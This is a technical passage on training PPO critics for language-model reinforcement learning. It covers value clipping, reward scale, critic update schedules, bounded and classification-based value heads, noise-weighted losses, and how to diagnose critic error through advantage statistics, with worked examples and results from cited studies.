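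If the target lies inside the range, clipping never removes the gradient. For example, with a target of 0.1, a prediction of 0.3 has a larger error than the clipped value of 0.2, so the gradient still moves the prediction toward the target. Clipping therefore affects only tokens whose target is more than $\epsilon_v$ from the old prediction.

With pass/fail rewards, this can be every token, even for an accurate critic. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 for a prompt, the policy's success rate has risen to 0.9, and the clip range is 0.2. Below 0.7, successes pull the prediction up and failures pull it down, with a net pull toward 0.9. Above 0.7, successes stop contributing to the gradient but failures still pull the prediction down, so the average clipped loss is lowest at 0.7. The next batch starts from 0.7 and can reach 0.9. In this simplified case, clipping slows the critic but doesn't change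 the value it settles on.

The same delay can be useful when a batch is misleading. Suppose the true value is still 0.5 and the batch contains only one response to the prompt, a success. Several passes over the data could move the prediction toward 1, but with clipping, that response stops raising the prediction once it reaches 0.7.

### Why predictions can still leave the range

Before the first optimizer step on a batch, the critic still has the weights that produced the old predictions. Every $V_\phi(s_t)$ equals $V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, so clipping is inactive and the gradient is that of the plain squared error. This assumes that the network always gives the same output for the same input. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so that PPO's probability ratios start at 1. Turning it off also keeps the old and new values equal before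 the first step.

The first step can move a prediction well outside the clipping range, because the step's size depends on the gradient, the learning rate and the optimizer, but not on $\epsilon_v$. If the step moves a prediction from 0 to 0.6 when the limit is 0.2, the token's gradient vanishes on the next step, and nothing brings the prediction back to 0.2. The prediction may keep moving, because other tokens still update the weights that all predictions share.

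*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about PPO's policy clipping, which has the same structure as value clipping. In the paper's runs on a simulated humanoid, the largest probability ratios consistently exceeded the limit. A critic's predictions can also change a lot on one batch. In the example log from verl's *Quickstart*, the average prediction rose during the first update by more than 16 times a clip range of 0.2.

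Value clipping is weaker than two methods with similar names or aims. Qi and colleagues bound predictions to the reward range, which prevents the critic from outputting values outside that range. Gradient clipping limits the size of the combined gradient from all tokens.

Value clipping does nothing if the critic takes only one step per batch, unless the old predictions come from an earlier version of the critic. Zhou and colleagues set a value-clipping range of 0.2 for their PPO and *VAPO* baselines, but the critic made one pass over each batch as a single mini-batch, so the setting had no effect. Their own method, EasyPPO, splits the batch into four mini-batches, so clipping can act on the last three.

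### What the clip fraction counts

The value clip fraction is the share of tokens whose clipped error is larger than their unclipped error, which makes the gradient zero. A token at −0.3 in the table above is outside the clipping range but would not count. Hugging Face's TRL logs the average fraction as `val/clipfrac_avg`.

The first step always contributes zero to this average. TRL defaults to four passes over each batch with one mini-batch per pass, or four steps, so the average can't exceed 75%. An average of 70% would mean nearly all tokens lost their gradient after the first step.

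The value clip fraction can be zero because the predictions are accurate and stable, because the learning rate is too low to move them by $\epsilon_v$, or because the critic takes only one step per batch.

### The range depends on the reward scale

PPO's policy clipping applies to a ratio of probabilities, so a range of 0.2 always means 20%. The value clipping range $\epsilon_v$ is in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the same $\epsilon_v$ ten times as tight relative to the returns.

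The 0.2 value range comes from OpenAI's Baselines library, which used 0.2 for both policy and value clipping, as Engstrom and colleagues describe. Baselines also divided rewards by the standard deviation of their running discounted sum, so the value range applied to rescaled returns. By default, Hugging Face's TRL still sets the value range to 0.2 but leaves optional reward rescaling off.

A clip range of 0.2 is wide for rewards between 0 and 1, since five moves of that size cover every possible value. On T1's median task, where the reward can't exceed 0.2, a single move covers them all.

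Learned reward scores can vary by many times the clip range. The standard deviation of validation scores from Huang and colleagues' reward models averaged between 1.4 and 1.9, depending on model size, and the smallest model's scores spanned about 69 times the clip range. One summary in their paper scored 4.5. A critic that starts at zero and moves its prediction by about 0.2 per batch needs 23 batches to reach that score. A critic copied from the reward model may start near −5 on an unfinished summary and would then need 48 batches.

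This delay matters more in shorter runs. Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses in batches of 512, so 48 batches were about 2.5% of their training. In a run of 200 batches, the same delay would take up almost a quarter of the training.

The delay is also more harmful when the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1. In that case, a critic whose initial predictions are too low biases the policy toward short responses, and the delay prolongs this bias. If every prediction is 4.5 too low and $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage is 4.5 too high at the end marker but only 0.35 too high 50 tokens earlier. Subtracting the batch mean doesn't remove this difference.

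### A slow critic in the logs

Suppose the returns average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The critic starts by predicting 0 everywhere, trains on Monte Carlo targets, and raises all its predictions by 0.2 per batch.

| Batches completed | Mean prediction | Mean prediction minus mean return | Mean squared error | EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −4.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −3.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
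| 10 | 2.0 | −2.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The clearest sign that clipping is limiting the critic is that the gap between the mean prediction and the mean return shrinks by about the same amount on every batch. The value loss falls smoothly, which can look like healthy learning, but explained variance stays at zero throughout, as it does for any constant prediction. If the first step on each batch moves the predictions outside the clipping range, the clip fraction will start near its maximum, because almost every return is far above the old prediction.

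With bootstrapped targets, the clip fraction can be low even when the value predictions are far too low. At $\lambda=0.95$, if all old predictions are 0 and the final reward is 4.5, the target for a token with $n$ tokens after it is $4.5\times0.95^n$. This is more than 0.2 only for the last 61 tokens. In a 1,000-token response, clipping can therefore remove the gradient for at most about 6% of the tokens, even though all the predictions are 4.5 too low. In a 53-token summary, it can remove the gradient for every token.

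A low learning rate can also make the gap close slowly, but the clip fraction is then near zero. To tell the two causes apart, a developer can restart from the same checkpoint with a much larger $\epsilon_v$ and train for a few batches. If the gap closes faster, clipping was slowing the critic's training. A warmup on a frozen policy is a good time to turn clipping off, since the warmup is meant to move the predictions to the right level quickly.

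### Tests on control tasks

Value clipping came from PPO's code rather than the original paper, which trains the critic with an ordinary squared error. Engstrom and colleagues list the clipped loss among nine details of the Baselines implementation that the original paper barely described or left out.

Engstrom and colleagues tested four PPO implementation details, including value clipping, by training agents with all 16 on/off combinations on two simulated walking tasks. They ran each combination with five random seeds, using the learning rate that worked best for that combination. Reward scaling, network initialization and a decreasing learning rate each had a significant effect, and the agents needed all three to reach the highest reward. Engstrom and colleagues don't include value clipping among the details that mattered.

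In a larger study, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found that value clipping lowered performance at every threshold they tried, and they recommend against it. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks while varying over 50 design choices. In the clipping experiment, they also varied related settings at random, such as the advantage estimator and its parameters, and compared the 95th percentile of performance with and without clipping.

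The same study suggests that the scale of the values matters. Normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two others and hurt significantly on the fifth. Andrychowicz and colleagues aren't sure why, but suspect that it changes how fast the critic learns. Clipping could do harm in the same way, although they didn't test this.

These results may not carry over to language models. The agents in these studies were small networks trained from scratch that collected rewards throughout an episode, so their returns could grow a lot as they improved. By contrast, a critic for pass/fail math problems never has to move a prediction by more than 1.

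### Settings and evidence for language models

No language-model study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared otherwise identical runs with and without value clipping. The closest test is from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues combined value clipping with several ways of rescaling or clipping rewards and advantages in chat experiments with a learned reward model. Changes to the advantages conflicted with value clipping. Two configurations converged, one with reward scaling and value clipping, and the other with normalized and clipped rewards and advantages but no value clipping.

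This is weak evidence either way, because training could converge with or without value clipping, and the two configurations also differed in other respects. Zheng and colleagues kept value clipping in their final recipe, along with reward normalization and clipping, which at least keep the rewards on a scale where a fixed range for value clipping makes sense.

More recent work mostly adopts the range of 0.2 without testing it.

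| Setup | Clip range | Reward scale | Critic steps per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL defaults | 0.2 | Depends on the reward model | 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.2 | Learned scores, standard deviation 1.4 to 1.9 | 4 |
| T1 | 0.2 | Passed tests divided by 20, mean about 0.35 | Probably 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, PPO baseline | 0.2 | 0 to 1, or −1 and 1 for math | 1 |
| EasyPPO | 0.2 | 0 to 1, or −1 and 1 for math | 4 |

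The entry for T1 is an inference. Yang and colleagues describe one optimizer step per batch for the policy, and if the critic followed the same schedule, clipping had no effect in that run either. In verl and NeMo RL, a recipe can override the library's default range, so users may want to check their own configuration.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* calls value clipping a stabilization detail that many implementations omit. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains policies to evade malware detectors, credits it with better stability when rewards are large or the critic has not yet converged. A fixed clipping range also slows the critic most under those conditions, so the benefit depends on whether sudden jumps or slow learning is the bigger problem in a given run.

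EasyPPO's experiments are weak evidence that clipping is not enough to keep a critic stable. Zhou and colleagues split each coding batch into four mini-batches, and clipping with a range of 0.2 could act on three of the four steps. But without their reweighting of noisy prompts, performance collapsed and did not recover.

Plain squared error is the better starting point for a critic that takes several steps per batch, since the only clear result on value clipping is negative. Developers who need clipping, for example because repeated passes make the critic fit noise, should set the range relative to the spread of the returns. A range of 0.2 on evenly split pass/fail rewards, which have a standard deviation of 0.5, is equivalent to a range of about 0.6 on scores with a standard deviation of 1.5.

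## Adjusting the critic's loss, output range and update schedule

Value clipping keeps the critic from moving too far on one batch, but many critics have the opposite problem and fall behind the policy. Others predict values that no response could receive, have updates dominated by a few noisy prompts, or learn poorly under squared error. A remedy for one of these faults can worsen another. For example, extra critic updates help a lagging critic but also make it easier for the critic to fit noise. Almost all the evidence comes from automatically scored tasks. Two experiments used an AI judge, and none used a reward model trained on human preferences.

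### A critic that falls behind the policy

The learning rate and the number of optimizer steps together limit how far the critic can move on each batch. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of its gradient. A critic with five times the policy's learning rate and two steps for each policy step can therefore move about ten times as far as the policy.

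| Recipe | Critic learning rate relative to policy | Critic steps per policy step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, PPO baseline | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| EasyPPO | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hou and colleagues | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Qi and colleagues, small math test | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 5 | 12 | 60 |

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, each iteration collects 64 responses to each of 128 prompts. The policy takes a single step on all 8,192 responses, while the critic splits them into 12 mini-batches and takes a step on each. Extra steps are less risky for the critic than for the policy. Each policy step makes the responses a little more outdated, but a critic step doesn't change the policy, so the returns remain valid samples of what the critic has to predict.

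The 32-billion-parameter model from this recipe scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for a DeepSeek model that started from the same base and trained for ten times as many steps. But DeepSeek used GRPO and different data, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* has no run with fewer critic steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 12 steps contributed.

Hou and colleagues tested the number of critic updates while training a 30-billion-parameter model to solve math problems with Python. Their critic made two passes over each batch of 128 rollouts. They also froze the critic's attention layers, the parts of the network that let each token draw on earlier ones. The critic's gradients had been much larger than the policy's, and most of the instability came from the attention layers. They suspect that pretrained attention already finds the relevant tokens, so the critic only has to learn how to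 use them.

| Variant | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers also trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| No critic, average of the prompt's last 8 rewards as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The second update improved both scores, and the critic's EV was clearly higher after about 400 steps. Freezing attention raised one benchmark score by 6.7 points but the other by only 0.3. Each score appears to come from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

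A separate experiment shows why a critic that adapts quickly is useful. Hou and colleagues trained a model to write in a style that an AI judge rewarded, and changed the preferred style twice during training. They compared their critic with a baseline equal to the average of the last 128 rewards. After each change, this average still included rewards from before the change, and the policy recovered more slowly than it did with the critic.

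Faster critic updates do not make up for a very poor start. *Li²SAO* reproduces Hou and colleagues' method with a 4-billion-parameter model but without their large-scale value pretraining. Its critic, also with frozen attention, started as a copy of the policy and trained alone for 10 steps. When policy updates began, EV was about −3 on math and −5 on math with a Python tool. Without the tool, the model trailed GRPO by 9.9 percentage points at step 100 and 1.7 at step 500. With the tool, it trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 at step 500.

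*Li²SAO* attributes the early deficit to the cold critic. This explanation fits the tool-use runs, where training accuracy was behind from the start. It fits the math runs less well, because their accuracy fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive.

The proposed remedy delays the policy's use of the critic. At first, the policy samples eight responses per prompt and learns from a group baseline, while the critic learns to predict the difference between each response's reward and its group's average. Training switches to single rollouts and GAE once the critic has, for 10 steps in a row, explained more than 20% of the variance in these differences and correctly ranked more than 65% of the pairs with different outcomes. The switch happens at step 150 at the latest.

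At step 100, this schedule scored 42.5% on math, compared with 35.1% for GRPO and 25.2% for the version with a cold critic. At step 500, the three scores were, in the same order, 67.0%, 63.6% and 61.9%. The readiness test checks the critic only at the last token, where nearly the whole response is visible, so a critic could pass while its predictions at early tokens are still poor.

Zhou and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence on the number of critic steps per batch. On their coding task, they split each batch of 512 responses into 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 critic mini-batches and lowered the learning rate as the number of steps rose. With 16 steps, the critic could still move about four times as far per batch as with one. More steps brought EV above zero sooner, but later in training EV was higher with 4 or 8 steps than with fewer or more.

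Raising EV this way does not guarantee a better policy. In preliminary runs for T1, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate relative to the policy's, which greatly improved EV but left reward flat.

### Predictions outside the reward range

A standard critic ends in a linear layer, which can output any number. If rewards are 0 or 1, a prediction of 1.2 is certainly wrong, and at $\lambda=1$ it gives a negative advantage even to a correct response. Qi and colleagues prevent this by passing the linear layer's output $z_\phi$ through a scaled arctangent:

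$$V_\phi(s_t)=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z_\phi(s_t)\right).$$

An output of 0 gives the middle of the reward range, and no finite output reaches either end. At $\lambda=1$, the advantage is therefore always positive for a response with the highest possible reward and always negative for one with the lowest. This is not guaranteed when $\lambda<1$.

The arctangent curve flattens toward both ends. For rewards between 0 and 1, the linear layer must output 3.1 to predict 0.9 and 31.8 to predict 0.99, so the critic learns slowly when it has to predict values close to either limit. A sigmoid, the more familiar way to bound an output, reaches 0.99 at 4.6 but is much flatter when the linear layer's output is extreme. At $z=10$ the arctangent's slope is about 70 times the sigmoid's, so with the arctangent a critic that starts with an extreme wrong output can correct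 it sooner. Qi and colleagues do not report a comparison of the two.

Qi and colleagues first tested the bound on their set of 1,460 math problems, with $\lambda=0.99$ for both networks. Without the bound, the linear critic predicted values outside the reward range, and training was unstable. With it, the training reward approached 1. They call this run stable, but the same setup was the unstable one in their test of Monte Carlo targets, so the bound evidently helped but did not eliminate the instability.

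They repeated the ablation on about 40,300 problems, starting from their full recipe with a critic that could see the reference answers. Without the bound on the critic's predictions, training reward rose more slowly and accuracy on AIME 2025 was lower. Their recipe also beat an existing critic recipe in larger comparisons, which included two 30-billion-parameter models. But it both bounded the predictions and stopped normalizing the advantages, so the bound may explain only part of the improvement.

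The method needs a known reward range, which a learned reward model doesn't provide. Developers could clip the scores to a fixed range, but this would make the highest scores indistinguishable. A KL penalty in the reward can also push the return below the lowest possible score, and the bound would then prevent the critic from predicting some true values.

### Showing the critic the reference answer

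A critic may predict badly because it can't determine whether the response is leading to a correct answer. In the Canberra example, it must have learned the capital of Australia to recognize that the policy has just named it. If the critic's input also includes the reference answer, it only has to compare the response with that answer.

Developers can give the critic the reference answer because they discard the critic after training. The policy still receives only the prompt, so nothing changes in deployment. The critic's target also stays the same, because each prompt has one reference answer and the average return from a given prefix is therefore the same whether or not the critic receives that answer. Since the answer doesn't depend on the policy's next token, the critic's prediction remains a valid baseline.

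On the 1,460 problems, Qi and colleagues found that the reference answer raised EV and made the training reward rise faster and more steadily. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. A likely reason is that a better critic helped the policy fit the small problem set sooner, and further training on it then hurt performance on new problems.

On the 40,300 problems, where overfitting was less of a concern, giving the critic the answer improved training speed, EV and AIME 2025 accuracy. Official solutions also helped modestly, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one. Qi and colleagues also tested open-ended prompts, where an AI judge scored each response against a written rubric. Giving the critic the rubric raised EV but did not improve the policy. They suggest the task was simple enough for an ordinary critic.

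Reference answers are therefore most promising when the dataset is large and the correct answer is hard to infer from the prompt. A held-out benchmark is particularly important here, because both training reward and EV can keep improving after the policy starts to overfit.

### Noisy prompts that dominate the update

Even a critic with the right inputs and output range learns from random returns, and these vary much more for some prompts than for others. One attempt at an open-ended coding problem may receive almost no reward and the next a high one, while every attempt at another problem receives about the same reward.

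This return noise enters the critic's squared gradient alongside the prediction error, and Zhou and colleagues' derivation is short. Suppose the critic's last layer is linear, so that $V_\phi(s)=W^\top h(s)$, where $h(s)$ is the network's internal representation of the prefix. For a return $R$ and the loss $\tfrac12(V_\phi(s)-R)^2$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$g=(V_\phi(s)-R)\,h(s).$$

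Averaged over many returns from the same prefix, this gradient is $(V_\phi(s)-V^\pi(s))\,h(s)$, which is zero when the prediction is correct. Individual gradients are not zero, however, because $R$ still varies. Their average squared size is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\mid s\big]=\|h(s)\|^2\Big[\underbrace{(V_\phi(s)-V^\pi(s))^2}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}_{\text{return noise}}\Big].$$

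Suppose the critic's prediction is 0.05 away from the mean return on each of two prompts, whose returns have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.30. The squared error plus the variance of the returns is 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005 for the first prompt and 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925 for the second. The second prompt's average squared gradient is therefore more than 18 times as large, with 97% of it due to noise in the returns, although the critic needs the same correction on both prompts.

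EasyPPO reduces this imbalance by dividing each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns. With the weight $w(s)=1/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}$, the average squared gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|w(s)\,g\|^2\mid s\big]=\|h(s)\|^2\left[\frac{(V_\phi(s)-V^\pi(s))^2}{\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)}+1\right].$$

The noise term is now 1 for every prompt. In the example, the totals are 2.0 for the steady prompt and 1.03 for the noisy one, so the prompt with the clearer signal has more influence. If the standard deviations are known, the weights don't change the best prediction for any prefix, because they multiply the loss for every return from that prefix by the same number.

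Zhou and colleagues estimate one standard deviation per prompt from its 16 or 32 responses, including truncated ones, and use it for every token. They set a minimum standard deviation because otherwise a group with identical returns would get an infinite weight. For pass/fail rewards and groups of 16, the minimum is 0.125. A group with no successes then gets about twice the weight of a group with one success, and four times the weight of an evenly split group.

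Estimating the weights from the same responses that train the critic introduces a bias, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 44% of groups, and those groups get the largest weight. A prediction of about 0.03, not 0.05, then minimizes the weighted loss at the prompt, so the critic learns to underestimate the policy's success rate on hard problems. It learns to overestimate the rate on problems that the policy nearly always solves.

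The method also needs several responses per prompt, so it loses one of the main advantages of a critic. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the noise beforehand and updating the estimates during training, but they leave this to future work.

### Smaller mini-batches limit the damage from outliers

Weighting doesn't remove every outlier, so EasyPPO also uses gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit $c$. If one response pushes the norm to ten times the limit, clipping also divides the contributions of the other responses in that mini-batch by ten.

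With 512 responses in a single mini-batch, an outlier can therefore outweigh the other 511. Splitting them into four mini-batches of 128 increases the outlier's effect within its own mini-batch but leaves the 384 responses in the other three unaffected. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified case in which the critic's weights stay fixed. With $B$ responses in mini-batches of $m$ and a clipping threshold of $c$, changing one response can move the average clipped gradient by at most $2cm/B$. The bound is $2c$ for one mini-batch and $0.5c$ for four.

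Smaller mini-batches make each step noisier, because the variance of a mini-batch's gradient is proportional to $1/m$. This trade-off may explain why 16 mini-batches helped EV early on but 4 or 8 gave better results later. At first, prediction errors are large and the critic benefits from many steps. Later, most of the gradient is noise, so averaging over more responses helps more.

An ablation on the coding task shows that smaller mini-batches can also hurt performance. Without noise weights, performance dropped but recovered when the critic used one mini-batch per batch, and collapsed permanently when it used four. With the weights, both versions kept their gains. The learning rate was the same throughout, so the critic with four mini-batches could also change up to four times as much per batch. The collapse may have come from these larger changes as well as from the noisier gradients.

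### EasyPPO's results

EasyPPO combines the noise weights, four critic mini-batches, and filtering of truncated responses for the policy only. Zhou and colleagues tested it with 9-billion-parameter models on open-ended coding, competition math and Search-R1, a question-answering task in which the model uses a search engine. The table gives each method's best validation score.

| Method | Coding (FrontierCS) | Math (AIME 2024) | Search-R1 |
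|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO with policy-only filtering | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| *VAPO* | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The gains over PPO are 14.9% on coding, 9.5% on search and 2.3% on math. Coding has continuous scores, so the noise probably varies most there, and the theory predicts the largest gain where it does. It is harder to explain why search gains more than math, since both have pass/fail rewards.

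Best scores understate the difference in stability, because a run's best score still counts if the run later collapses. EasyPPO did not collapse on any task, while every other method collapsed on at least one. But the table has only one run per method and task, and the 1.46-point gap on math is equivalent to less than half a problem on the 30-problem AIME.

Zhou and colleagues checked whether their results were due to luck by running EasyPPO and PPO with policy-only filtering three times each on the coding task, with different initial critics. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the policy-only filtering runs did. This is encouraging but weak evidence. If two of the six runs were bound to collapse regardless of method, there would still be a one in five chance that both were policy-only filtering runs. The test also covered only one task and about 170 steps, and did not include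 ordinary PPO.

### Turning value prediction into classification

The remedies so far keep the squared-error loss. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces it with a classification loss called HL-Gauss (a histogram loss with Gaussian targets). Researchers had already used classification losses elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where they often made value functions easier to train. For math problems graded pass/fail, the method has five steps.

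1. Divide the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 equal bins, each about 0.012 wide.
2. Replace the critic's single output with 101 outputs, and apply a softmax to turn them into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_{101}$.
3. Turn each return $y$ into a target distribution. Center a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma=0.009$ on $y$, and let $q_i$ be the share of its mass that falls in bin $i$. A return of 1 puts about 49% of the mass in the bin that contains 1 and most of the rest in the two neighboring bins.
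4. Train the critic with the cross-entropy loss $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$.
5. Compute the predicted value as the average of the bin centers $z_i$ weighted by their probabilities, $V=\sum_i p_i z_i$, and use it in GAE as usual.

The range extends slightly beyond 0 and 1 so that the normal distribution around each return fits inside it. The policy update stays the same, and the larger output layer barely increases model size or training time.

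Classification and squared error train the critic toward the same value. If a prefix leads to success 70% of the time, squared error is lowest when the critic predicts 0.7. The classification loss is lowest when the critic puts 70% of the probability around 1 and 30% around 0, which also gives a value of 0.7. Any benefit of classification must therefore come from how the critic learns that value.

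*Start Classifying* suggests two reasons that may be part of the explanation. With squared error, the critic has a single output, so the gradient from one prefix can change the network's final internal representation only along the direction set by that output's weights. With 101 outputs, the gradient can combine many directions. The second reason is that spreading the target over neighboring bins keeps the critic from putting all its probability in one bin, which would slow learning.

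It compares several critics on five math competitions, using a 7-billion-parameter model, to find out which part matters. The Bernoulli critic predicts the probability of success. The one-hot critic assigns the whole target to one bin, and the two-hot critic splits it between the two nearest bins so that their weighted average equals the target.

| Critic | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of 256 attempts |
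|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.9 | 38.5 |
| Bernoulli | 15.5 | 45.7 |
| One-hot | 14.9 | 43.6 |
| Two-hot | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| HL-Gauss, $\sigma=0.009$ | 18.7 | 48.1 |
| HL-Gauss, $\sigma=0.012$ | 17.0 | 46.0 |
| HL-Gauss, $\sigma=0.024$ | 16.5 | 44.5 |

With every classification critic, the policy solved more problems at least once, but only the two-hot and HL-Gauss critics raised its average accuracy. *Start Classifying* concludes that the smoothed target matters, and that neither classification nor extra outputs alone explain the gain.

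The gap between the one-hot and two-hot critics should be interpreted with caution. With $\lambda=1$, the only returns are 0 and 1, and both lie very close to the center of a bin. If the two critics used the same bins as HL-Gauss, the two-hot target put about 92% of its mass in the bin where the one-hot target put all of it. Despite this similarity, average accuracy differed by 2.7 points, almost as much as the 2.9 points between HL-Gauss and squared error. Either training is surprisingly sensitive to the target or the scores vary a lot between runs.

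The Bernoulli result is also relevant to Qi and colleagues' bound. The Bernoulli critic predicts a probability, so its output stays between 0 and 1, but its average accuracy was no better than that of the unbounded squared-error critic. Qi and colleagues saw clearer benefits from their bound when the policy's $\lambda$ was below 1, where out-of-range predictions can do more harm than at $\lambda=1$.

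HL-Gauss also outperformed squared error in the paper's other tests. Average accuracy rose from 15.3 to 17.2 on the same competitions with a 4-billion-parameter model, from 37.5 to 39.2 on math with a Python tool, and from 44.9 to 47.1 on Search-R1. *Start Classifying* reports better-calibrated values and more balanced advantages.

### Why HL-Gauss did worse in EasyPPO's comparison

Zhou and colleagues later used HL-Gauss as a baseline and found it less stable. It collapsed on coding, where even its best score was below ordinary PPO's, and its performance on Search-R1 declined late in training.

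The two studies disagree less about peak scores than this suggests. Both report a gain of two to three points over PPO on Search-R1. They share only one math benchmark, AIME 2024, where HL-Gauss scored 0.9 points higher than squared error in *Start Classifying* and 0.9 points lower in Zhou and colleagues' test. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Their training setups were also quite different.

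| Setting | *Start Classifying* | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Math model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base |
| Response limit in math training | 3,072 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
| Math rewards | 0 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| Critic steps per math batch | 16, judging by the batch sizes | 1 |
| Open-ended coding | Not tested | Continuous scores, 32,768-token limit |

Both studies used 101 bins, $\lambda=1$, a 30-step warmup and the same learning rates. The number of critic steps may matter most, because at the same learning rate a critic that takes 16 steps per batch can follow the policy much more closely than one that takes a single step. EasyPPO took four steps, so its advantage over HL-Gauss does not come from the loss function alone.

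HL-Gauss had also not been tried before on a task like the coding task. The task's returns are continuous and their noise varies widely between prompts, but a classification loss does not give noisy prompts less weight. Noise weights and classification address different faults, so developers could combine them, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. HL-Gauss is an easy change to try on pass/fail tasks with moderately long responses, while the available evidence favors squared error with noise weights on long, continuously scored tasks.

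## Finding critic errors in the advantages

Changing the critic's loss or output layer affects the policy only through the advantages, so the advantages show which critic errors reach the policy. The published measurements come from automatically scored tasks, but the formulas below also hold for learned rewards.

### What the mean and variance reveal

At $\lambda=1$ the advantage of token $i$ is $\hat A_i=G_i-V_i$. Averaging over a batch gives

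$$\frac1N\sum_i\hat A_i=\frac1N\sum_i(G_i-V_i)=-b,$$

where $b$ is the critic's average error, the mean prediction minus the mean return. A mean advantage of +0.2 therefore says that the predictions are 0.2 too low on average. The variance follows from the definition of explained variance (EV):

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)=\mathrm{Var}(G-V)=(1-\mathrm{EV})\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

For this reason, *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) treats EV at $\lambda=1$ as a direct measure of how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages. When Kumar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to call tools, the critic's EV on held-out rollouts rose from 0.52 after warmup to 0.79. At $\lambda=1$, the standard deviation of the advantages would be 69% of that of the returns with an EV of 0.52, and 46% with an EV of 0.79.

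T1's first critic started at an EV of −33.6. At that value, the variance of the advantages would be 34.6 times that of the returns, and their standard deviation 5.9 times as large. For evenly split pass/fail rewards, the advantages would have a standard deviation of 2.9, although none should be larger than 1 in magnitude. If the predictions were unrelated to the returns, they would account for 97% of the advantages' variance. Averaging the noise down to the level of a constant baseline would take roughly 35 times as many rollouts. Zhou and colleagues also saw large negative swings in EV, with ordinary PPO on search questions and with the *VAPO* recipe on both search and math.

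Neither formula holds when $\lambda$ is below 1. If every prediction is 0.2 too low and $\lambda=0.95$, the error noticeably changes the advantages of only the last few dozen tokens, and the mean advantage over a 1,000-token response is off by 0.004. Logging $G-V$ separately makes the error visible whatever $\lambda$ the policy uses.

### A critic that lags behind the policy

Suppose the policy's success rate rises from 40% to 60% on every prompt while the critic still predicts 0.4. Some lag is normal, because the critic predicts values for each new batch before training on it.

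| Critic | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, predicts 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lagging, predicts 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Lagging, after subtracting the batch mean | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

The lagging critic's mean advantage is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2. This error doesn't show up in EV because both critics predict a constant and so have an EV of 0. Subtracting the batch mean fully corrects the advantages, but only because the error is the same everywhere.

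Two other critics can produce the same mean advantage of +0.2. In one case, the success rate rises from 40% to 80% on half the prompts and stays at 40% on the rest, but the critic predicts 0.4 for all of them. In the other, every prompt has a 60% success rate, but the critic predicts 0.2 during the first half of each response and 0.6 during the second.

| Where the error is | Mean advantage before subtraction | After subtracting 0.2 |
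|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | +0.2 | 0 |
| Improved prompts only | +0.4 on improved prompts, 0 on the rest | +0.2 and −0.2 |
| First half of each response only | +0.4 in the first half, 0 in the second | +0.2 and −0.2 |

The advantages on the unimproved prompts were already correct, at +0.6 for a success and −0.4 for a failure. Subtracting the batch mean changes them to +0.4 and −0.6, which moves half of the error to prompts that had none.

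At $\lambda=1$ the remaining errors add noise to the first gradient step on a batch but no bias. With a lower $\lambda$, the third critic also biases the policy, because its prediction jumps halfway through the response and the tokens just before the jump get credit for it.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan et al., 2026) divides the critic's squared error along similar lines, into the error in each response's average value and the error in how the value changes within the response. Subtracting one number from the whole batch can't correct the second error, and it corrects the first only to the extent that all responses share it.

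### What to plot before normalization

Normalized advantages always have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so plots of them don't show the raw mean and standard deviation, which are the two most useful numbers. In the first step of verl's example log, the raw advantages at $\lambda=1$ would have ranged from −11 to 16, but the logged normalized values looked ordinary.

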